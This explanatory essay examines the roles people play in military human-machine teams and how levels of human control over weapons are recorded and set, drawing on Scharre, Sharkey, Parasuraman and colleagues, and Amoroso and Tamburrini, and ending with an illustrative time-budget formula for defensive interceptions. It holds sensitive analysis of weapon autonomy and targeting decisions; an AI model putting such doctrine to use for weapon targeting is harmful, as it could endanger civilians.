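# Human roles and levels of human control in military human-machine teams

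## The three roles people play when a weapon is used

A military human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that share the tasks of one job, such as defending an air base against mortar fire or searching surveillance video for targets. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), a report from a Washington think tank, lists four parts of such a team: the humans, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces the humans use. The machines can be physical, such as the "loyal wingmen" that several air forces are developing, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead of a piloted aircraft and take tasks from its pilot. The Atlantic Council also includes software. The US programme Project Maven, for example, detects and tags objects and people in imagery and other intelligence so that human analysts know where to look first. A decision-support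 system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or plans for a person to approve.

Machines in these teams now do much of what soldiers and commanders once did. One person may still be there because the weapon would miss without them, another because somebody has to judge whether to kill, and another because the machine might go wrong.

### The steps of an engagement and the vocabulary of control

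An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selecting the target to the effect. The work in and around it falls into six steps:

1. Find: detect something that may be a target.
2. Identify: work out what it is, whether an enemy radar, a friendly aircraft or a church.
3. Track: keep its position up to date.
4. Decide: settle whether to attack it, and with what.
5. Fire: release the weapon and, with some weapons, guide it.
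6. Assess: check what the weapon hit and whether the job is done.

A person or a machine can do almost any of these, and the division of work between them is usually described in terms of a "loop". Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, distinguishes three arrangements. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each engagement. With a person on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With people out of the loop, the machine acts once someone has activated it, and nobody can intervene in time. A household thermostat works this way while its owner is away, and the owner learns how it behaved after coming home.

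Scharre argues that the difference matters because of what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. If a failing gun system begins a new engagement every five seconds, and its supervisor needs twenty seconds to notice the fault and stop it, four engagements go wrong. If the same system had to wait for approval each time, an alert person could limit the damage to one engagement. If nobody could intervene, it could continue until it ran out of ammunition.

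Human alertness is the weak point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of law and automated decisions well beyond the military, lists it among the known failures of people in the loop, along with rubber-stamping and "skill fade", the loss of human ability from leaving work to machines. Experiments have since measured automation bias in military tasks.

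Such worries lie behind the demand for meaningful human control, which requires that human control over force be substantial, and more than the press of a button. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of debate, in papers it circulated from 2013. They think the phrase's vagueness helped it spread, since states that disagreed about definitions could still discuss it.

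Accounts of what meaningful human control requires overlap but differ. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) identifies three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what effective control requires. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from later literature. These also cover training, information and testing, but add a means of intervening, with enough time to understand the situation and intervene, and a framework of accountability covering the system's whole life.

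Hepworth and colleagues find the idea too restrictive for machines that act on a commander's general intent, and would use the term "command" instead. They note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". No binding rule is yet based on either term. In November 2026, states at the UN talks agreed to hold more talks and left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

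### Operator, moral agent, failsafe

"Control" in all these formulas covers several jobs at once. Scharre separates them by asking what people actually did in the weapon systems of 2016, and finds three roles:

- The essential operator is a person without whom the weapon cannot complete an engagement accurately.
- The moral agent judges whether using force is right and lawful in this case, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians, and answers for that judgement.
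- The failsafe is able to notice that the system is failing, or that circumstances have changed, and to stop or alter it in time.

One person can hold all three roles. Scharre's example comes from the air campaign over Kosovo, and *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015) gives the original account. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E strike aircraft set out to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. They carried the AGM-130, a missile with a 2,000-pound warhead and an infrared sensor in its nose. The weapons officer in the back seat watched the sensor's picture and flew the missile by remote control. One crew launched at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, but they still could not see a radar as the missile closed in.

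Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the two men saw what looked like a tower, then realised it was a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. Recognising the building, looking around it and choosing somewhere harmless took nine seconds. Aircrew who later studied the tape could make out an Orthodox church but nothing they could positively identify as a radar.

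In Scharre's reading of the case, the crew were essential operators because they had to steer the missile. They were moral agents because they weighed the target against the probable damage to a church, and failsafes because they were still watching and able to act when the scene differed from what they expected. The missile had worked perfectly. The fault lay in the coordinates or the intelligence behind them, so the failsafe role has to cover cases where a working weapon is sent to the wrong target as well as cases where the weapon malfunctions.

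One movement of the controls served all three roles, so the case alone cannot show which role saved the church. Pietrucha thinks the crew would probably have ditched the missile even if they had found the radar close to the church. The target would then have been where it should be and the weapon on course, so the only reason to turn away would have been moral. If there had been no radar and no church, only an empty barn, a crew might have aborted simply because the target was missing. They would then have been acting as a failsafe, which calls for little moral judgement.

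Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel who was among the aircrew reviewing the tape, tells the story to argue that fighters need people in them, and he picks cases where the crew succeeded. He adds that two weeks later a four-aircraft flight he led found another church in the crosshairs and ditched its weapons too, and that a second flight on the same strike found a private car and a busload of nuns and took its weapons home. The accounts show that trained crews with a live picture can catch and avert such mistakes in seconds, but not how often crews saw them too late or never saw them.

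### When the operator role disappears

A GPS-guided bomb flies itself to a set of coordinates, so nobody needs to steer it after release. Scharre points out that the crew can still remain moral agents and failsafes if a data link lets them abort the bomb in flight and they can see the target area just before impact. In a footnote, he adds that they also need enough time, a condition that has since become more important. The pressures that made it attractive to automate the steering may also take that time away.

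These conditions are easy to overlook because the older missile met the first two as a by-product. The weapons officer over Serbia had a picture of the church because he needed one to steer the missile. A GPS-guided bomb hits its coordinates equally well without a camera or a link, so a designer who considers only accuracy has no reason to include either. Without them, the crew cannot act on moral judgement or new information after releasing the bomb. Removing the operator can therefore remove the failsafe even if nobody decided to remove it.

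These roles are also separated in civilian life. Scharre mentions life support, where machines keep the patient alive and people make the moral judgement whether to continue, and modern airliners, where automation does most of the flying and the pilots are there largely in case it fails. A person could also be an essential operator and little else, though this is less familiar. Scharre's ideal is the "centaur", a team in which the human directs and the machine assists. Sparrow and Henschke, writing in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, expect future teams to be "minotaurs" more often, in which an artificial intelligence controls, supervises or commands people. A soldier who carries out such a system's instructions might be essential to the attack but make no judgements about it and have no power to stop it.

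Scharre took the idea of the centaur from chess, where for a time after 1997 teams of a human and a computer beat either one alone. In 2016 he already acknowledged that in games with 30 to 60 seconds per move the human added nothing and might introduce errors, and he expected the same to become true of slower games as computers improved. Chess is also a poor guide to weapons because a chess move harms nobody, so a human who no longer improves the moves has no job left, but a person who adds nothing to a weapon's accuracy may still have two jobs.

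### Why a role is different from a level of control

A person's role is the purpose they serve, while their level of control is how much say they have in a given decision, from making all of it to being unable to intervene. "In the loop" and "on the loop" refer to levels of control, but people often use them as if they referred to roles.

The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which defends bases against incoming rounds, shows the difference. Radars detect and track the rounds, and the software draws a "Do Not Engage" sector around each friendly aircraft. Scharre judges that such a system could in theory complete engagements safely and lawfully by itself, but a person must still approve each one. One operator he quotes explained that people check that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then press the button that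 authorises the shot. They do not aim the gun. The level of human control is therefore high, but the role is almost purely that of a failsafe, because a mortar round in flight raises few moral questions.

Two other people might have the same button as the C-RAM operator. An officer approves targets proposed by a decision-support system and must decide whether each strike justifies the civilian deaths it may cause. A sensor operator approves contacts because the software cannot reliably tell a tank from a decoy. All three are in the loop in the same sense, but their roles differ in what would happen without them. Without the sensor operator, the weapon would hit the wrong things. Without the officer, it may hit the intended target when nobody has judged that it should. Removing the C-RAM operator would change nothing on most days, but it would matter when the radar picture is wrong.

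The three also need different equipment, information and preparation, and an instruction to "keep a human in the loop" provides none of these. The sensor operator needs a sharp image and practice with decoys. The officer needs to know who is in the building and what the strike would achieve. The C-RAM operator needs a source of information that does not share the software's faults, and a way to stay attentive through long periods when the software is right.

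A person can also keep the same role while the level of human control changes. Scharre counts at least 30 countries that operate defensive systems similar to C-RAM that can switch to a supervised mode, in which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. The supervisor is still a failsafe, but now has to notice the fault unprompted, and the weapon may wrongly engage several targets before that happens.

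Crootof and colleagues found the same confusion across the law of automated decisions. They distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may fill, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing a process down and carrying the liability. Unless lawmakers specify which role they intend and equip the person for it, that person may be powerless or may add errors. In military use, the equivalent risk is an operator who approves everything. Scharre therefore treats training in judgement and a culture of responsibility as necessary for filling the roles.

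The roles also differ in when a person can carry them out, which matters to a current US dispute. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on US policy, argues that the Department of War should define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions, and warns that automation bias is worst in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Deveraux's approach suits the moral agent role fairly well, because a commander can do much of the judging beforehand by choosing the place, the hours and the kinds of target. A failsafe cannot work in advance, because there is nothing to notice until something has gone wrong. A policy that counts only judgement before activation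 could therefore provide for a moral agent but no failsafe.

### A trio that adds answerability

Scharre describes the roles people play, while *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) identifies three roles they must continue to play: fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor. The essential operator is not among them because no principle of law or ethics requires a person to operate the controls if a machine steers better.

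Each of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles rests on a separate argument. The argument for the fail-safe actor comes from the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that image-recognition systems have made errors no soldier would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle. Even a machine that outperforms soldiers on average will sometimes fail where a person would have seen the problem, so a person has to be in a position to catch it. Their fail-safe actor protects civilians above all. Scharre's also guards against shooting down friendly aircraft and unintended escalation, which matter to commanders even when no law has been broken.

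The role of accountability attractor comes from criminal law. To convict someone of a war crime, a court must normally establish intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon attacks civilians after a bizarre perceptual error, the commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen it, and the engineers, programmers and weapons reviewers can each say they played only a small part. An act that would be a crime if a soldier had done it may then go unpunished. Human control therefore has to be close enough to the decision for somebody to be justly held responsible. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That is true, but it does not solve the problem of intent, because everyone in the chain may have made a decision without knowing enough to be guilty.

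The role of moral agency enactor is based on human dignity, which is taken to require that a decision to kill trace back to a human intention, because otherwise the victim is not acknowledged as a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote an opponent, the philosopher Susanne Burri, who sees no more disrespect in an algorithm's choice of an enemy combatant than in a lion's choice of prey. They reply that she reduces a decision about life and death to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Scharre's moral agent is there to judge the particular case well, so a machine that judged as well as a good officer would weaken his reason for having one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object even to a machine whose verdicts were always right, because they think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to make the decision.

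They require people to fill all three roles whenever a weapon is used, but the level of control may vary with the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's capabilities. For systems that shoot down incoming rockets, they would accept a person who only supervises and can veto an attack. For most other weapons, they want a person to choose the targets, unless states agree on an exception.

Scharre also mentions accountability, but as one of the things that make a human moral agent valuable. The person who makes the moral judgement may not be the one accountable for the strike. Over Serbia, the weapons officer made the final judgement, but the operations centre supplied the coordinates. If cloud had hidden the church until impact, the crew would have had little to answer for, and whoever picked the target would have had to explain the strike. The crew would have been largely responsible if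 they had seen the church clearly and let the strike go ahead.

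## Recording which decisions people make and which machines make

An assessor needs a record of what people do in a weapon system before judging whether it lets a person act as a moral agent or a failsafe. A person may control one step of an engagement and see almost nothing of the others, so a useful record lists each of the system's functions, from finding a target to checking the damage, with its level of human control. It covers every mode the system can switch into and names who is allowed to switch modes.

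Several scales record which decisions people make and which machines make. They address different problems, and the same weapon can look closely controlled on one and barely controlled on another.

### Ten levels from undersea robotics

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea vehicles, not weapons. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate these vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, to search underwater and recover objects. At the time, people commonly thought of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter this idea and never intended them as guidance for designers.

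The usual wording is the one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). In paraphrase:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
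6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

At higher levels the machine does more and the person does less, but the steps between levels are not equal. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the machine holds fire at level 5, which requires approval, but shoots at level 6, which gives the operator only a veto. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That makes no difference to a target already hit, but if the weapon fires repeatedly, a supervisor who learns of each shot may be able to prevent the next one.

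### A separate level for each function

Few systems are equally automated throughout. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions and let each have its own level:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and gathering of data. In an engagement, this covers finding a target and most of tracking it.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean, such as identifying an object or predicting its path.
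- Decision and action selection is choosing what to do.
- Action implementation is doing it, which for a weapon means firing and guiding.

Assessing a strike repeats the gathering and analysis after the weapon has hit.

The ten levels fit the decision function best, since they concern options, approval and veto. For gathering and analysis, a more useful measure is how much information the machine hides. When software highlights a suspicious vehicle in a video, the analyst can still see the rest of the street and compare the vehicle with it. The analyst cannot make that comparison if the software shows only the vehicles it has flagged.

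This model was meant for designers, unlike the 1978 report. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer picks a provisional level of automation for a function, then considers how it would affect the remaining people's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and skills. The designer next considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The procedure is based on the observation that automation takes away some of people's work and changes the rest.

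### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this research to weapons. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed to describe weapons by the kind of human supervision they have instead of calling them autonomous or semi-autonomous, so that it would be clearer who commands a weapon and who is responsible for it. The levels also appear in Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short guide for diplomats:

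1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a restricted time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey calls level 1 of this scale the ideal, thinks level 2 could be acceptable, and rejects the other three. His reasons come from psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, favours whatever somebody has just suggested, and ignores missing evidence. Someone relying on it might mistake farm workers loading rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles, or assume that a man firing a gun is hostile without noticing the wolf that is after his goats.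 Deliberation could correct these mistakes, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

At level 3, a person sees the machine's suggestion before thinking about the target, so automation bias can affect their judgment. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who worked by approving them became significantly less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer having people choose rather than approve, though it does not show that approval is useless for every kind of weapon and target.

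Level 4 adds time pressure. It also adds a legal difficulty, because an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, while the law of war contains presumptions that protect civilians. Sharkey cites the Patriot missile system as an example of what hurried vetoes lead to. During the Iraq war, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

Sharkey also sets five conditions for human control to be meaningful. The commander or operator should:

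- have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
- be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely incidental and accidental effects;
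- have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

At level 2, a person chooses from a list but does not necessarily deliberate. Sharkey thinks a ranked list is particularly risky, because people tend to accept the top entry unless they have time to compare it with the rest without distraction. An assessor who records "level 2" therefore still has to find out whether the person is deliberating.

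### Three systems on the same scales

Three systems show how the coding works. The first is a rocket-defence gun like C-RAM, with its approval button. The second is the same kind of gun in automatic mode, under a supervisor. The third is a headquarters where software ranks possible targets, an officer approves strikes from the list, and aircrews carry them out.

| | Gun waiting for a button press | Gun in automatic mode | Ranked list and approving officer |
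|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine | Machine | Mostly machine |
| Analysing it | Machine, with a quick human check | Machine | Machine scores and ranks |
| Deciding, on the ten-level scale | 5 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Carrying out the attack | Machine | Machine | Aircrew |
| Sharkey's level | 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Place in the loop | In | On, if there is time to intervene | In |
| Who can still stop it | Operator, by not pressing | Supervisor, perhaps only after the first shot | Officer, then aircrew |

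Two of the columns contain double codes because the system's design does not determine which code applies. The automatic gun is at level 6 on the ten-level scale if its supervisor has time to veto each engagement, and at level 7 if it fires too soon for that but reports every shot. If the software mistakes two friendly helicopters for rockets, an alert supervisor can save both at level 6. At level 7 the first is lost, but the supervisor may save the second.

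Sharkey's scale puts the gun at level 4 if there is a usable veto and at level 5 if there is none. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow the scale but reword level 4. In their version, a human supervises the weapon and can override its choices and abort the attack, but there is no mention of a restricted time to do so before the attack begins. A gun that fires its first shot too quickly for a veto could still count as level 4 under their wording, because the supervisor can stop the rest of the attack. "Level 4" may therefore mean different amounts of control in different documents, so a record should state whose definition it uses and whether the level applies to one shot or to a whole attack.

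How the ranked list is coded depends on how the officer uses it. An officer who compares several entries is at level 3 on the ten-level scale and level 2 on Sharkey's. If another officer with the same software and orders looks only at the top entry and accepts or rejects it, the levels are 4 and 3. Log files help to distinguish these two uses, but not conclusively. An officer who took the top entry 97 times in 100 either had a very good ranking or had stopped comparing entries.

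A more serious difference between the scales is what counts as control. The ten-level scale measures how much the computer does, while Sharkey's is meant to measure how well a person can deliberate. If a crew works out coordinates by hand and drops an unguided bomb through thick cloud, the crew is at level 1 on the ten-level scale, where the person does everything. It falls short of level 1 on Sharkey's scale because nobody can see the target area or react to a change in it.

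Sharkey's verdicts also produce an odd ranking. The gun that fires only after a button press is at level 3, which is unacceptable, while the ranked list could be acceptable at level 2. Yet the gun shoots at mortar rounds, and the list may be of people. The verdicts make sense when a target's legitimacy is in doubt, which is seldom true of a mortar round in flight. Sharkey's own organisation allowed for this in 2014, when it said that such defences work in structured, uncluttered surroundings, with little risk to civilians and constant human monitoring (quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*).

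Reducing any of these columns to one number would lose most of what an assessor needs. "Level 5" fairly describes the decision to fire the waiting gun, but it doesn't show how little the operator knows about the incoming object beyond what the radar and software display. For the ranked list, a single code for the officer leaves out the aircrew, who may be the last people able to notice a mistake. It also doesn't show that software has already excluded some possible targets, which the officer will never see.

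### Modes and who may switch them

Many weapons need more than one column because the level of human control depends on the mode in use. The original British Brimstone missile searched for targets on its own within an area the aircrew designated. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let the crew pick the target with a laser, because the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The resulting dual-mode Brimstone can be close to level 1 on Sharkey's scale on one flight and close to level 5 on the next.

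For each mode, the record should state who may select it, in what circumstances, and how the operator can tell that it is on. It should also cover mode changes that nobody orders, such as any the weapon makes when it loses its data link. An entry for the rocket-defence gun might read: "Only the battery commander may select automatic mode, and only when rounds arrive faster than the operator can approve firing at them. The operator may return the gun to approval mode at any time. The gun never changes mode by itself."

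Rarely used modes deserve as much attention as the normal one. Someone who visits the gun on an ordinary day will see an operator approve every shot and will code the gun as "in the loop". If the commander selects automatic mode for one hour a year, that hour will probably fall during a heavy attack, when friendly aircraft are in the air and the people at the screens are tired. The commander who selects this mode is also deciding about every engagement that follows, and so takes over part of the judgement that the operator exercised for each shot.

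### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, urged the US Defense Department to abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the people using it. They also gave the impression that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission, when in practice some functions may need a person while the machine handles others at the same time.

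Part of the Defense Science Board's complaint was that the armed services had misused Sheridan's levels. The levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but the services treated them as roadmaps, with each level as the next milestone. Developers built the functions that a level required and neglected the displays and tools that would have shown operators whether the system was pursuing the right priorities. According to the board, the resulting designs worked poorly in unforeseen conditions and needed extra people to fill the gaps.

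The task force thought the Pentagon used too little automation, and that talk of levels encouraged fears of machines acting without limits. It offered the reassurance that people supervise all systems to some degree, but this is less reassuring for weapons, because a person who launches one can't necessarily stop it if something goes wrong.

As a replacement, the task force proposed examining each design in three ways. The first is by rank, since the operator of a vehicle or sensor, the team leader and the mission commander each have functions that a person or a computer could perform. The second is by time, since the best division of work may change over the course of a mission. The third is by the trade-offs the design makes, often without anyone noticing. For example, a planning program that is very efficient in familiar situations may leave its users stuck with the wrong plan when something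 new happens.

Assigning a level to each function answers much of this criticism, and Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed it twelve years earlier. The table above can show the gun as fully automatic in one row and dependent on a person in another without contradiction. An assessor can add columns for the phases of a mission, as for modes, and rows for people of different rank. But a table cannot easily capture how people and machines work together. Two guns could have identical codes even if one displays the reasons for classifying an object as a rocket and the other displays only a red dot.

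The codes may also be limited in what they can predict. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real life. The codes are still useful for describing who is supposed to do what, but they do not show how many bad targets an officer who chooses from a list will reject.

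### Choosing the level by rule

Once the record exists, somebody has to say what level of control the job requires. The simplest policy is to set one level for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini examine three versions of it and reject them all:

- "Boxed autonomy" corresponds to level 5 on their version of Sharkey's scale. Commanders set limits on the area, the time and the kinds of target, and the weapon chooses within them. This suits known targets at mapped positions. It suits the Harpy NG less well, an Israeli munition that can circle for hours in search of targets and may still be circling when civilians enter the box.
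- "Denied autonomy" forbids machines to select and attack targets at all. It would outlaw Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx naval gun, defences against incoming missiles and rockets that few people object to.
- "Supervised autonomy", level 4, would permit those defences. It would also permit attack weapons so fast that their supervisors could do little but watch.

They would not make approval, level 3, the general rule either, because of automation bias. Instead they propose rules of the form "if this mission, place and weapon, then this level", with the conditions grouped under three headings. "What" covers whether the mission is attack or defence, whether people chose the targets beforehand, and whether the targets are humans or objects. "Where" covers how orderly the surroundings are and whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous machines may be present.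 "How" covers abilities that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, loitering and operating in a swarm, each of which is a reason for more human control.

The default is level 1 or 2, and any level with less human control requires an exception that states have agreed on. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 4 for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, since requiring a human decision for every shot could endanger the people being defended. They would extend this to Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets, but not where there are many civilians. Level 3 might be acceptable where communications are too poor for level 1 or 2, provided that either people chose the targets during planning and need only confirm that nothing has changed, or the surroundings are as simple as the high seas. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on where and when the system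 operates were so tight that every targeting decision could be traced to a person.

The rules nearly reverse Sharkey's ranking of the three systems in the table. Both versions of the gun pass, as long as the supervisor of the automatic one can really intervene. The ranked list passes only while the officer chooses from it. If the officer merely approves the top entry, the system is at level 3, and the exception for planned targets does not apply because it covers only targets that people picked.

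The wording of the "if" strongly affects which level of control applies. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed level 4 for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles", which would include a gun that shoots at people approaching a base. Their 2020 wording excludes such a gun because it requires the targets to be objects. The 2019 proposal also names deserts as places where approval may be enough, even for attacks on people, because civilians are absent, but a civilian like Sharkey's goatherd might well live in a desert.

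A uniform level is easier to state and leaves less room for argument about whether a place counts as orderly. However, it treats the rocket-defence gun and the Harpy alike, or distinguishes them only by whether someone is watching. The US delegation to the UN talks has also said that there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", but the United States has opposed binding regulation, so states that agree levels should vary still don't agree on who should set them. A strict default would protect civilians only when the state using the weapon had accepted it. An armed force could still adopt the same rules for its own weapons without waiting for a treaty.

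The conditions in such rules can also change after launch, for example if civilians enter an empty area or an enemy moves a radar next to a school. Each rule therefore needs an instruction for what the weapon does when its "if" condition stops being true. A rocket-defence gun can go back to waiting for approval, but a loitering munition without a data link cannot, so its users have to be confident before launch that the conditions will hold for as long as it can fly.

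## Working out how much time a person has to decide

A supervisor's right to veto an attack is useless if the weapon fires before the supervisor has understood what is on the screen. Whoever sets the level of control therefore needs to know how many seconds the person will have and how many the person needs. A system runs at "machine speed" when decisions fall due faster than a person can make them, so the term depends on the person as well as the machine. An assessor can estimate both times before anyone buys the weapon.

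### The time budget for a defensive shot

Suppose a missile is flying towards a ship that carries interceptors. The time budget, T, is what remains for a human decision after subtracting the time that the threat and the machine use up:

T = (D − d)/v − d/u − L

- D is the distance at which the ship's sensors detect the threat.
- d is the distance at which the interceptor must meet it.
- v is the threat's speed.
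- u is the interceptor's average speed.
- L is the machine's own delay, while the radar confirms the track, the computer works out the shot and the launcher responds.

The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from the point of detection to the meeting point. The interceptor has to get there by the same moment, and its flight takes d/u. The machine's delay takes a further L. The person has to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and press the button in the time that remains.

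These values are illustrative and describe no real system: D is 25 km, d is 5 km, u is 700 metres per second and L is 8 seconds. The interceptor needs 7.1 seconds to reach the meeting point, so the defence uses 15.1 seconds regardless of the threat's speed. A threat at 300 metres per second covers the 20 km in 66.7 seconds, which leaves about 52 seconds to decide. A threat at 850 metres per second takes 23.5 seconds, which leaves about 8. The second threat is less than three times as fast, but it leaves only about a sixth of the decision time because the 15.1 seconds stay the same.

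If four threats arrive together and one person deals with them in turn, each gets a quarter of the budget:

| Threat speed | One threat | Four threats, one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 51 seconds | 13 seconds each |
| 850 m/s | 8 seconds | 2 seconds each |

These figures are generous because they assume that the radar detects the threat at full range, that the threat flies straight at a constant speed, and that the launcher can fire at all four without a pause. A missile that skims the sea may stay below the horizon until it is much closer than 25 km.

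Crews in the Red Sea have had about this much time to decide. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper of the US Navy told CBS in 2024 that an anti-ship ballistic missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, took about 75 seconds from launch to impact. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot. Everything else in the formula took up the remaining minute. In Rev's transcript of the interview, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Cooper puts the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1,340 metres per second. The imaginary ship above would have no time to decide against a missile that fast, so a real destroyer must detect such missiles from much further away.

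According to CBS News, four American warships had by then shot down more than a dozen of these missiles. Trained crews who expect an attack can evidently decide in that time, at least when they only have to judge whether an object is an inbound missile. The number of successful shots does not show how well the crews would have recognised something they should not shoot down.

### How long a person needs

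*AC 90-48D CHG 1*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular advising pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions, estimates reaction time step by step. It allows 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1.0 to recognise it as an aircraft, 5.0 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4.0 to decide which way to turn and 0.4 to move the controls. The aircraft takes another 2.0 seconds to respond, for a total of 12.5. The formula already includes the machine's delay in L, so T should be compared with the pilot's own 10.5 seconds. Looking up from a screen can add to that time. The eyes need one or two seconds to refocus from an instrument panel to a distant aircraft, according to General Aviation News' *Rash of mid-air collisions leads FAA to update see and avoid AC* (2022).

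By this measure, the operator of the imaginary ship has ample time to decide about one slow missile, just enough for four, and too little for even one fast missile. The measure is rough. An operator on alert with a radar warning may be quicker than a pilot scanning an empty sky, but the pilot only has to choose between left and right, and turning the wrong way is a different kind of mistake from shooting down an airliner.

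Understanding and deciding take nine of the 10.5 seconds, so a better button would save almost no time. A better display could save several seconds by showing a collision course that the radar computes immediately. That would cut the operator's time to about 5.5 seconds, within the time available for one fast missile. However, an operator who accepts the computed course without checking it cannot catch an error in it, and so stops being a failsafe for that part of the engagement.

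Research on self-driving cars shows how widely human response times vary. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how long drivers take to resume control from automation, found an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the situation and what the driver had been doing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because drivers also have to understand the traffic around them.

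The average decision time is therefore the wrong figure to compare with T. If operators need 10.5 seconds on average, they will often need more, and the slow cases will tend to be the confusing ones, where a human check is most useful. A safer figure is the time within which, say, 95 in 100 trained operators reach the right answer when they are tired and several alarms are sounding.

With the illustrative values, automatic fire turns a miss into a hit only against single threats travelling at between about 780 and 1,320 metres per second. Below that range, a person who needs 10.5 seconds has time to approve each shot. Above it, the time budget is negative, and even a machine that fires without asking cannot meet the threat at 5 km. A designer who wants automatic mode for slower threats has to give another reason, such as the number that may arrive at once. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic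 Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) gives this as the usual reason for switching a ship's close-in guns to automatic mode.

### Speed the threat imposes and speed a force chooses

The formula applies to a defender who will be hit if nobody acts in time. Scharre contrasts this with defending a position against attackers on foot, who move slowly enough that the time taken to authorise a shot matters little. If an operator pauses for ten seconds, a missile travelling at 850 metres per second comes 8.5 km closer, a third of the distance at which the ship detected it, while a person running at 5 metres per second comes 50 metres closer. Scharre adds that mass charges have not been an effective way to overwhelm a defended position since the machine gun was invented, so the infantry equivalent of a missile salvo should be rare. He doubts that fully autonomous weapons that target people have much military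 use.

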